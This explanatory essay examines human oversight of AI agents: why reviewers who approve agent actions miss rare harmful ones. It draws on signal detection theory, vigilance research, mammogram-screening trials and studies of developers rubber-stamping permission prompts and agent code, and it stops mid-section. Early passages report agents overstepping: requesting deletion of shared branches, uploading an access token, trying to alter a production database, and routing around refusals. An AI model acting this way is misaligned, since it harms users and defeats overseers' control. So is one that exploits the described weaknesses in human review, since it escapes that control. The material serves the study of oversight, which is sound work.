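# Keeping human reviewers of AI systems attentive when almost every case is fine

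## What is hard about reviewing cases that are nearly all fine?

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight of AI as monitoring what an AI system does and stepping in when something looks wrong, and they judge it by how much it reduces harm. Much of this work is now approving what AI agents do. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. At an approval checkpoint, the agent stops before acting, and a person approves the action, rejects it or escalates it to someone else.

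A developer might work with a coding agent all day, mostly approving dull requests such as installing a package or running tests. Then the developer asks the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the shared server, matches them against a pattern and asks to run a delete command, although the developer may only have meant the copies on their own machine. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, adapted this example from its internal incident log for *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In other entries, the agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster and tried to alter a production database. Permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

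Suppose that one request in a thousand is harmful. This rate is an assumption, but a plausible one. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model graded about a million agent actions and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, a category that includes ordinary actions such as emailing a customer. To test an automatic screen, Anthropic looked for real examples of its agent overstepping and could assemble only 52.

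### Counting the outcomes

The base rate is the share of cases that are actually harmful, here 0.1%. A reviewer who approves a harmful case has missed it, and one who objects to a harmless case has raised a false alarm. The other two outcomes are correct: catching a harmful case and approving a harmless one. The table shows how three imaginary reviewers handle the same 10,000 cases, 10 of which are harmful.

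| Reviewer | Harmful, caught | Harmful, approved (miss) | Harmless, approved | Harmless, objected to (false alarm) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 10 | 9,990 | 0 | 99.90% |
| Looks closely, objects readily | 8 | 2 | 9,890 | 100 | 98.98% |
| Looks closely, objects rarely | 3 | 7 | 9,989 | 1 | 99.92% |

If ten of 10,000 cases are harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. A reviewer who catches eight of the ten but also stops 1% of the harmless cases is right about 99% of the time, and 100 of that reviewer's 108 objections are mistaken. Colleagues waiting for approvals will notice the 100 delays long before they notice that eight harmful cases were stopped.

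A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. That may well be true, but if only one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. People also refuse prompts for reasons unrelated to danger, so we can't tell from the approval rate alone whether they refused the right ones.

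The two close readers in the table are equally good at telling harmful cases from harmless ones, but one needs more suspicion than the other before objecting. Signal detection theory, a model of decisions under uncertainty, treats these two qualities separately. It places each case on a single scale of evidence of harm, where harmful cases lie higher on average but overlap with harmless ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups' averages, and the threshold (or criterion) is the point on the scale above which the reviewer objects.

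The best threshold depends on the base rate and on how bad each kind of error is. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) combines both with sensitivity in one model. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a reviewer at our base rate should object only when the evidence is 999 times likelier to come from a harmful case than from a harmless one. With bell-shaped distributions, that rule produces the third row of the table, where accuracy is the highest of the three but the reviewer approves seven of the ten harmful actions. If a miss is a thousand times worse than a false alarm, a reviewer with the same sensitivity should catch about nine of the ten and raise some 565 false alarms. "Be accurate" is therefore a bad instruction for this job, because a reviewer who follows it faithfully will approve most of the harmful actions.

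When detection falls, the cause may be lower sensitivity or a higher threshold. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) uses false alarms to tell them apart, since these increase when sensitivity falls and decrease when the threshold rises. If false alarms are close to zero from the start, they can hardly fall further, and the two causes look the same. This is probably the case in much routine approval work.

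### What engaged oversight can mean

People who ask for an engaged reviewer may want any of three things. They may want someone present, meaning a person who sees the prompt, answers it and has the power to refuse. They may want someone who examines the case, gathering evidence that could have led to a rejection. Or they may want someone who judges independently rather than simply adopting the verdict of the agent, a screening tool or a colleague who has already approved the case.

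It is easier to count whether a reviewer was present than whether they examined the case. Anthropic's report that 73% of agent actions appear to have a human in the loop measures only presence. Even a willing reviewer may see too little to examine an action properly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, which the prompt does not display. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports the paper analyses. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was too uninformative to support a real decision.

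A reviewer can examine a case carefully without checking it independently. For example, they may read the agent's own summary of a code change closely, find it coherent and approve the change, even though the agent selected all the evidence they saw. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for following a machine's recommendation instead of checking for oneself.

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set a more demanding standard. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met: causal power (the overseer can change what happens), epistemic access (the overseer knows enough about the system and the options), self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes self-control as acting autonomously and keeping one's attention on the task. A person answering a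 permission prompt can count on causal power at most, and sometimes not even on that. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the boundary.

Fitting intentions include a willingness to make the effort. According to Sterz and colleagues, oversight is not effective without it, even when the other three conditions are met. A reasonable reviewer can lose that willingness by calculating how rarely careful review would find a problem when nearly every case is fine.

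### The reviewer's private calculation

Looking closely at a case pays the reviewer only if

p × d × V > c

where p is the base rate, d the chance that a close look detects the harm, V the reviewer's personal gain from a catch, and c the cost of looking. Let p be 0.001 and d be 0.8. Let V be $500, counting any bonus, the credit and the clean-up the reviewer avoids. Let c be $2, which is two minutes at $60 an hour. The expected gain is 0.001 × 0.8 × $500 = $0.40, against a cost of $2.

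Each two-minute review costs five times what it returns. With the other numbers fixed, it would break even if a catch were worth $2,500, if the base rate of problems were one in 200, or if the same check took 24 seconds. At 200 prompts a day, the reviewer would spend six hours and forty minutes on reviews and make one catch every 1,250 prompts, or roughly every six working days.

V is what the reviewer gains, not what the harm would cost. If the harmful action would cost the company $50,000, the same two-minute look is worth $40 to the company but only 40 cents to the reviewer. The reviewer therefore has good reason to skip it.

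Security researchers encountered this problem well before AI agents. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are behaving rationally. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. Advice against it can then take up at most 0.98 seconds of each user's day before it wastes more time than the attack. Banks also refunded most fraud losses, so users had even less to lose. Herley also compares the total burden on all users with the total harm and finds that much of the advice leaves users as a whole worse off. With agent actions, a single miss can seriously harm people who never saw the prompt, so neglect that suits the reviewer may do more harm than good overall.

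Even a reviewer who treats other people's losses as their own will sometimes be right not to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who minimises total time, including time that others later spend on missed faults. If a fault takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair and ten hours to undo if missed, checking takes more time than it saves when the AI's error rate is below about 0.85%. At an error rate of one in a thousand, checking saves time only if a missed fault takes more than 83 hours to undo. Some agent actions, such as wiping a production database, could easily take that long to undo, but most would not.

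The reviewer also has to guess p, the base rate of errors. By Lijo's formula, it takes about 3,000 audited cases with no faults to establish with 95% confidence that an AI errs less than once in a thousand cases. Few developers have done such an audit. They rely on experience instead, and an agent that is nearly always fine seems to have a base rate near zero whether the true figure is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand.

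Real reviewers don't treat every case alike, which helps. In the model of *Queue & AI* (2026), the reviewer glances at a draft and checks it properly only if the risk seems high enough. That threshold rises when the reviewer's time is scarce and falls when a missed error costs more. Suppose the reviewer flags 2% of cases at a glance, and these include half of all the harmful ones. If 2.5% of the flagged cases are harmful, a close look at each is worth $10, well above its $2 cost. A close look at each of the remaining 98% is worth only about 20 cents, so the reviewer skips them, and the other half of the harmful cases get through because they resemble routine work.

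The neglect described so far is a choice, but fatigue is a different problem. A tired reviewer may want to look, and may even believe they are looking, and still fail to see. In terms of the inequality, fatigue lowers d and raises c, because the reviewer finds less in the same two minutes and the time feels longer. Since the 1940s, experiments have found that people watching for rare signals detect fewer of them as time passes. A larger reward for catches could reverse a decision not to look, but it may do little for someone who is already trying. Rational neglect can begin with the first case of the morning, while fatigue builds up over a session, so the two should also leave different traces. Approval logs are seldom enough to tell them apart, however. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that a long run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

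### How a DAO vote works

In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, a crowd carries out a comparable approval step. Members vote on spending and software changes with tokens recorded on a blockchain (a shared public ledger), and each member's voting power depends on how many tokens they hold. They can vote themselves or assign that power to a delegate, who votes on behalf of many. A proposal usually begins on a forum, and an informal poll often follows. Under *The Arbitrum DAO's Procedures*, which govern one of the larger DAOs, delegates should allow at least a week for the forum discussion. To call a binding vote, the sponsor needs a minimum number of tokens, which is 25,000 at Compound, a lending service. Voting at Compound lasts three days, and a proposal passes with a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favour. That minimum is Compound's version of a quorum, the least voting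 power that must take part for a result to count. The change can take effect only after a further two days, which gives people a last chance to notice that the crowd has approved something harmful.

Outsiders can study these votes directly, whereas for a company's approval prompts they depend on whatever summaries the company publishes. The ledger records which address voted, which way, when and with how many tokens, so outsiders can also count the tokens that were not used to vote. Falk, Pathan and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain Governance*, collected the complete voting histories of four DAOs through the end of 2022, about 450 proposals. A recorded vote doesn't prove that the voter examined the proposal, but the voter has much the same personal incentives as the developer. Someone who holds 0.1% of the tokens bears roughly $1,000 of a $1 million loss, but has to read just as much code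 to prevent it as someone who holds half of them.

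## Why do people miss rare events, and how large is the effect?

Experiments with rare targets have found two effects that people often confuse. People watching for targets detect fewer of them as a long session goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. People searching for targets also miss a larger share when targets are rare than when they are common, and this prevalence effect occurs even in short sessions. Either effect could impair a reviewer of AI actions, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

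### Mackworth's clock

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airmen watching radar sets were missing German submarines. Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a blank clock face. Its pointer moved in small equal steps, about one a second, and occasionally made a double step. Observers pressed a button whenever they saw a double step. There were 12 of these in each half hour, at irregular intervals, so roughly one step in 150 was a target.

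The standard session lasted two hours. In the results Mackworth published in 1948, observers caught about 85% of the double jumps in the first half hour and a little under 75% in each half hour after that. The miss rate therefore rose from about 15% to more than 25%, with most of the increase occurring by the second half hour.

Mackworth also found that a half-hour break after the first thirty minutes brought detection back to its starting level. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) add that a telephone call or feedback on performance could also reduce or remove the decline. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

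Hundreds of laboratory studies have since found a decline, sometimes beginning within five minutes, according to *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* (Gyles, Yamani and McCarley). The size of the decline varies a good deal. Teichner (1972) compared 37 studies that used simple signals and found that detection depended largely on how well people did at the start and on the kind of signal.

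### Rarity without a long watch

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search pictures for a target and varied how often one appeared. People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Mackworth's double jump lasted only an instant, so an observer who looked away missed it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening work, the picture stays up until the searcher chooses to move on. People still miss rare targets, even when they could keep looking.

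If these rates held for the ten harmful agent actions in the earlier example, a reviewer would miss fewer than one of them in the first condition and three in the second. But that example assumed a base rate of one in a thousand, ten times lower than the lowest in the experiment. Researchers seldom test rates that low, because they would have to show each person a thousand pictures to present one target.

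Researchers have since found the effect in searches for letters, skin lesions and road hazards. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when those targets appear in a tenth of the displays or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

Trained professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms (breast X-rays), half showing cancer, into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, spreading them over nine months so that cancer remained about as rare as usual. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

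Rarity may not account for the whole gap. The radiologists in the later session presumably knew that they were in a study and that no patient was waiting for the answer, so the two settings differed in more than the base rate. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists airport security officers among other professionals susceptible to the effect. Miss rates at real checkpoints can be much higher, up to 95% by one count, but we can't tell how much of that comes from rarity without a matching test in which weapons are common.

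### Four explanations

The most popular explanation of the vigilance decrement is resource depletion, the idea that watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of mental energy. Grier (2003) cites studies in which people became more tired and restless over a watch, had more headaches and ended in a worse mood. If this explanation is right, rest and shorter sessions should help. Mackworth's half-hour break fits the theory well, but the telephone call fits less well because answering a telephone isn't rest.

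Other psychologists think that people miss rare events because they have too little to do, so their attention drifts to unrelated thoughts. In one version, resource control theory, mental capacity stays the same but people lose control over how they use it. If so, more varied or demanding work should help, and so should an interruption.

A third possibility is that watchers keep their sensitivity but raise their threshold for reporting a target. They may begin by expecting too many targets, then learn how rare these are. Klein and Feltmate describe Craig's analysis of 30 studies, which supports this. Observers at first made more reports than there were targets, and the ratio then fell towards one report per target.

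A higher threshold can also explain much of the prevalence effect. In an experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), people looked for a slightly larger disc in a row of six, and the share of rows containing one varied from 2% to 36%. When targets were rarer, people made fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms. Both tended to fall as the session went on, while sensitivity stayed the same.

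If people miss rare targets because of their threshold for reporting a target, a remedy has to change how often they expect one or how much they mind missing one. Any extra catches will come with extra false alarms. Rewards change how much people mind a miss, although *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that prevalence had a stronger influence than reward when the two conflicted.

Finally, people may stop searching too soon. When targets are rare, searchers decide more quickly that there is nothing to find. Eye-tracking studies described in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* suggest that in more than a third of missed cancers, the radiologist never looked directly at the area around the tumour. After giving the same answer hundreds of times, people may also press the "absent" key out of habit before they have finished deciding, which *Comparing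 Breast Screening Protocols* calls a motor response bias. The same could happen with an "approve" button.

The explanations are compatible, and Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once. They do lead to different expectations about remedies.

| Main cause | What should raise detection | What should happen to false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Rest, shorter sessions, lighter work | Fall, as sensitivity recovers |
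| Mind-wandering | Variety, interruptions, more engaging work | Rise slightly, as people respond more often |
| Raised threshold | More frequent targets, or costlier misses | Rise |
| Early quitting | Making sure the reviewer covers the whole case | Rise slightly, as people find more to object to |

The results of attempts to reduce the prevalence effect fit the threshold explanation best. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven manipulations that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare targets, and false alarms also rose. The failure of forced slowing doesn't rule out early quitting, because people can wait without searching.

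### Can people still tell the difference?

The choice of remedy depends partly on whether tired observers lose sensitivity. In a meta-analysis of 42 studies, See and colleagues (1995) concluded that they often do, with an average fall of 0.71 on a standardised scale. Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this loss could be an illusion, because false alarms in modern vigilance tasks are often too rare from the start to fall measurably.

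Suppose an observer's threshold rises so that they catch 70% of targets instead of 80%, while the averages for targets and non-targets stay four standard deviations apart. False alarms should fall from about 8 to about 2.5 per 10,000 non-targets. In a session with 500 non-targets, the experimenter will probably record no false alarms either before or after the change. Because detection falls and false alarms appear unchanged, the result looks like a loss of sensitivity, even though only the threshold has changed.

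To get round this, Thomson and colleagues had people read words and respond to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, some of the other words named animals without four legs, which are easier to mistake for targets. These near misses produced enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers compared only the responses to targets and near misses, the threshold still rose over time but sensitivity did not fall. Klein and Feltmate accept that floor effects can create false declines in sensitivity, but think Thomson and colleagues overlooked a lot of earlier evidence for real ones.

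Recent models also allow for attention lapses, in which the observer stops taking in the evidence and guesses. Researchers can separate lapses from the other causes by varying how obvious the targets are and plotting detection against obviousness. A higher threshold shifts the whole curve sideways, because people need a more obvious target before they respond. Lower sensitivity flattens the curve. Lapses lower its top end, because an inattentive observer can miss even very obvious targets.

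McCarley and Yamani (2021) used this method and found signs of all three changes. Later studies have mostly found two of them, a higher threshold and more lapses. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* reanalysed data from 553 people and attributed the decline to these two changes. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* found changes in threshold, lapses and guessing but not in sensitivity, and *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* gave a similar account of a different task. Gyles and colleagues conclude from such work that a rising threshold accounts for most of the drop in detection.

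These results weaken the case for depletion as the main cause, although a depleted person might well lapse more often. The theory also does not specify how much detection should fall, or when. McCarley's *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls it "at best a qualitative and vague model".

The difference matters to supervisors because a reviewer whose threshold for flagging a problem has risen will let borderline cases through but should still stop a command that plainly wipes a database, while one whose attention has lapsed may approve that command too.

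### The mammogram trial

The strongest evidence against applying Mackworth's result to skilled work comes from breast screening in England, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms. They work through batches of about 35 women, normally in the same order. If readers become less vigilant during a batch, both will be least vigilant for the same women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested a simple remedy in which one reader starts from the other end of the batch.

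The trial ran for a year at each of 46 screening centres, with 360 qualified readers and 1,194,147 women. Software randomly assigned each batch to the same order or opposite orders just before a reader opened it. Based on earlier records, the researchers thought that readers might find one extra cancer for every 2,000 women if they used opposite orders.

Having the two readers work in opposite orders made no detectable difference to how many cancers they found. They found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.02 percentage points worse to 0.04 points better. Even the top of that range would mean only one extra cancer found per 2,500 women, which is less than the researchers had hoped for. The two readers also disagreed about equally often in both groups, although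 they should have disagreed more in opposite orders if their vigilance had been peaking on different women.

Second readers could have hidden a real effect by following the first reader's decision, which the software did not conceal at 30 of the 46 centres. But the 16 centres that did conceal it had the same detection rates, 0.88% and 0.87%.

The researchers also examined how individual readers changed during a batch. A reader was about as likely to detect a cancer in the fortieth woman as in the first (odds ratio 0.987, 95% confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048), while the share of women whom a reader wanted to recall for further tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. This analysis was exploratory rather than a randomised comparison, but it covered more than a million women. A batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes, which is long enough for most of the decline in a typical laboratory study to occur.

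Readers of screening mammograms often work through several batches without a break. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) tracked how their performance changed over as many as 200 women after a break, counting cancers found within three years of screening. The share of cancers that readers caught did not change measurably. The average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, with fewer false alarms.

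There was no clear loss in detection, but the data don't rule one out. The estimated odds ratio for detecting a cancer was 0.998 for every five further women, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Compounded over 200 women, the best estimate is a fall of about 8% in the odds of detection. The lower limit is a fall of about a fifth, and the data are also compatible with no fall.

### Why the readers held up

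The 2024 paper suggests that readers raised their threshold without missing many more cancers. At the start of a session they recall women with very faint signs, few of whom have cancer, so a higher threshold mostly removes false alarms. The paper borrows Wolfe and colleagues' model of the prevalence effect, in which searchers keep their sensitivity but require more evidence and stop looking sooner. If this explanation is right, the two effects share a mechanism, though they develop over different timescales.

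In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, the threshold shift led radiologists to miss slightly more cancers. Over the first 100 cases, false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000 women and cancers found fell by 0.2 per 1,000, or one more missed cancer for every 50 false alarms avoided. The study was observational, and radiologists who put difficult cases aside for later could have distorted the result.

Many AI reviewers are probably worse placed than the English readers to raise their threshold, because they already object to very little and so have few weak objections to give up. The reviewer in the earlier table caught three harmful actions in ten and raised one false alarm. If that reviewer's threshold rose further, almost all of the lost objections would be from those three catches.

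The mammogram readers also had advantages over Mackworth's observers. The images did not disappear, and readers could decide how long to spend on each one and when to take a break. They had good reason to care about the result. Each read at least 5,000 cases a year, took an annual test and took part in audits of their own performance. The trial can't show which of these advantages mattered. The only one a developer answering permission prompts may have is control over the pace.

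Psychologists disagree about how far the lesson extends. Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement comes entirely from the conditions researchers create to measure it. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argue nearly the opposite, that perfect sustained attention is impossible in principle. There are too few studies of people doing their real jobs to settle the matter. The 2024 paper found only four earlier ones, including the Norwegian study. A wartime report on radar operators found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes, while a later study of 16 radar operators found none. A study of airport baggage screeners found a decline when bags arrived quickly but barely any at lower workloads.

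On this evidence, Hancock's claim looks too strong, since radar operators and hurried baggage screeners did get worse. But the mammogram studies are far larger than the others, and they give reason to doubt that a skilled person who controls the pace will get worse within half an hour. Rarity could still cause such a person to miss cases. Cancer was rare in both arms of the trial and at every position in the batch, so any effect of rarity would have been present throughout.

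### From pictures to code and logs

Reviewing a code change is more like reading a mammogram than watching Mackworth's clock, because the change stays on the screen and the reviewer decides when to move on. Someone watching an agent's log scroll past in real time is closer to the wartime radar operator. Security analysts who read streams of automated alerts fall somewhere between the two. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes their work as tedious and monotonous, with most of the alerts being false. Permission prompts are different because they interrupt other work, so a developer may never settle into a continuous watch.

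The tasks also differ in what the reviewer has to find. Expert radiologists can sometimes sense that an image is abnormal within a quarter of a second, which may be why they can speed up with little loss of accuracy. A harmful command often looks just like a harmless one, as with the branch deletion and the setup script described earlier, and the reviewer has to look elsewhere for evidence of the harm. Early quitting is therefore likely to be a bigger problem in code review than it was for these readers, because even an alert reviewer will miss evidence they never look at.

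Vigilance experiments that use symbols or words instead of flashes or tones have had inconsistent results. In 1984 experiments described by Gyles and colleagues, Warm and colleagues showed people pairs of digits. When a target was any pair differing by no more than one, detection fell over time. When the two digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14, detection gradually rose. Other researchers could not reproduce this improvement, so people reviewing complicated material can't count on it. In the 1995 meta-analysis, fast tasks in which all the evidence was visible at once showed an average sensitivity loss of 0.47 with symbols and 0.74 with physical features such as brightness.

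Gyles and colleagues then ran their own experiment, which comes closer to monitoring a computer system. They asked people to imagine they were cybersecurity officers and showed them four three-digit numbers every 1.5 seconds, each representing the activity on one server. Normal activity averaged 490 and malicious activity 510, but the two overlapped so much that people had to estimate the average of all four numbers. One display in five was malicious. The session lasted 12 minutes, and the analysis included 180 people.

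Detection fell by only one percentage point between the first four minutes and the last four, and the uncertainty interval included zero. By the model's estimates, lapses rose from 5% to 7% of displays, and people became less likely to guess "malicious" during a lapse. But they also got better at estimating the averages, which offset part of the loss, and their threshold did not change.

The result suggests that judging symbols need not wear people down within a quarter of an hour, at least when they have to think about every display. But malicious displays were 200 times as common as harmful actions in the earlier example, so participants had little chance to learn to assume that a display was fine. They could also see all the evidence and only had to estimate a rough average. None of these experiments with digits and words required anyone to trace what a program would do or decide whether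 to spend another ten minutes on a case.

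## Do people who review AI work rubber-stamp it?

A reviewer rubber-stamps a case by approving it without examining it in a way that could have led them to reject it. Approval logs record the approval but not how the reviewer examined the case, so most studies of AI work rely on indirect signs. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests written by AI agents. A pull request is a proposed code change that someone reviews before a project adopts it. The reviewer can approve it, request changes or just comment. These 400 people wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025.

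The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change. The median time from opening a pull request to its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

Yu and colleagues also sorted the reviews into ten groups by experience. Between the first group and the last, requests for changes halved from 11.2% to 5.6%, comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79, and approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. These larger shifts may partly reflect who was in each group. If the groups were based on how many reviews a person had already written, the last group came mostly from the busiest reviewers, who may have been more lenient all along. Comments also fell between the two halves of each person's reviews, a comparison that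 avoids this problem.

The paper considers three explanations. Reviewers may have learnt, correctly, to trust the agents. They may have had too much to review. Or they may have stopped looking closely after many good experiences, which is the explanation the paper favours. Its main evidence is that reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review than before, while those whose rate barely moved commented about as much as before.

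### Better code would look much the same

Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. All four agents they compared received updates during 2025. The improvement would not have to be large. If reviewers approved exactly the changes that deserved it, both early and late, the share of changes that fell short would have to drop by about a tenth, from 69.9% to 63.2%, to account for the whole rise in approvals.

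The fall in comments doesn't settle the question either. The paper treats comments as a measure of how deeply people inspected the code, and argues that reviewers whose trust was justified would have kept inspecting as before. But reviewers often comment because they have found a problem, and someone who reads every line of a sound change may have nothing to write. Better code would therefore also lead the same people to approve more changes and comment less.

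| Sign | If reviewers look less closely | If the agents' code improves | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Rises | Rises | Rose |
| Requests for changes | Fall | Fall | Fell |
| Comments per review | Fall | Fall | Fell |
| Wait before review | No clear change | No clear change | Rose |
| Faults found later in approved code | Rise | Fall | Not measured |

Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of code written by people in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code 30.7% of the time and human code 37.8% of the time. By June, they approved agents' code about ten percentage points more often than human code, partly because the rate for human code had fallen to 29.1%. Reviewers therefore probably hadn't just become more lenient about everything, but improvements in the agents could also explain the divergence. The comparison uses monthly totals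 because only 26 reviewers had enough data for a within-reviewer comparison.

If the agents were improving for everyone, approval should rise with the date rather than with each reviewer's experience. The researchers found that experience predicted approval better than the date did. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and a median of 17 reviews per person left little data to separate the two effects. Experienced reviewers may also get better code from an agent, because after months of working with it they may have learnt which tasks to give it and how to describe them.

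The study is also a poor guide to what happens when nearly every case is fine. Even in the most experienced group, 58% of reviews did not end in approval, though most of those were comments rather than requests for changes. These reviewers were constantly reminded that an agent's code might need work. If their scrutiny still slipped, it may plausibly slip further where problems are rare, but the study has no such cases to test this.

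### Permission prompts

Developers answering an agent's permission prompts are much closer to the rare-event setting. Claude Code users were accepting 93% of these prompts when Anthropic introduced an automatic alternative. The August 2026 figure quoted earlier was 97%, so the refusal rate had more than halved. The agent may have made fewer objectionable requests, or users may have become quicker to accept prompts.

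Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. A plan describes the work ahead and is easy to have an opinion about, so people may well reject one just to improve it. The contrast with prompts suggests that users are willing to say no when they engage with a request, but it can't show how many of the prompts they approved were dangerous.

Anthropic tested this directly with 1,053 paid testers, who worked with the agent in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

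This is the most direct evidence of rubber-stamping in this section, because the right answer was known. It points mostly to neglect rather than fatigue. Testers already missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, so fatigue or habituation during the session can explain only a small part of the misses. The people who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so their sensitivity is uncertain. If they refused 3% of them, as ordinary users do, their averages for dangerous and harmless commands were about 0.8 standard deviations apart, compared with about 3.2 for the two close readers in the earlier table. After 50 prompts, the testers refused dangerous commands at a rate barely above that assumed 3%, which is close to what we would expect if they were not reading at all.

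However, the testers had little reason to care, because they were not working on their own code and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with its own automatic check. Developers protecting a real project would probably do better than 13.6%, but no comparable test shows by how much.

Experienced users often stop answering approval prompts altogether. In Anthropic's usage data from early 2026, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work an agent does between two messages from the user. Anthropic describes this as a shift towards letting the agent run and stepping in only when needed.

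That may be right, but interruptions could also have increased partly because users who have switched off approval prompts can no longer object by refusing one and have to interrupt instead. The news site The Decoder stressed that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Automatic approval and interruptions both roughly doubled, but about nine turns in ten still ran without an interruption. The figures don't show whether users interrupted the turns that mattered. Anthropic also notes that manual approval is the default, so some users may only have been changing a setting they never wanted.

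### Careful with code, less careful with actions

An agent's actions can do damage that never appears in the code it delivers. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how they review both their agents' code and their agents' actions. About half (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers.

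So careful code reviewers were not clearly more careful about actions (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.42), but the sample was too small to rule out a substantial difference.

A developer who will read all the finished code may reasonably approve an agent's file edits without a close look. But the code may not show that the agent read a password file or sent data to an outside server. The respondents drew some distinctions of this kind. Only 21% often approved the reading of secrets and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet and outside services.

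Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve more may also encounter more problems, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that awareness makes people careless. But it gives little support to the idea that warnings alone would make reviewers more careful. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving actions less carefully than others did, for six of the seven types of action.

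These findings rely on what developers said about themselves, and people may understate how often they approve things without reading them. Only 20% of the respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have struggled to check their own answers. The researchers did not aim for a representative sample, and they discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, mostly for signs of careless answering.

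### Checking without finding the fault

Some people skip review knowingly, and others don't notice they are skipping it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me* and heard both accounts. One had checked the AI's work at first, found it good and decided to stop checking. Another knew they were not checking enough and blamed poor discipline. A third said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." One interviewee started checking regularly again only after finding a citation to an article that didn't exist.

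The researchers then ran an experiment in which 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks despite containing a fault in the other two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that code could pass the checks without meeting every requirement.

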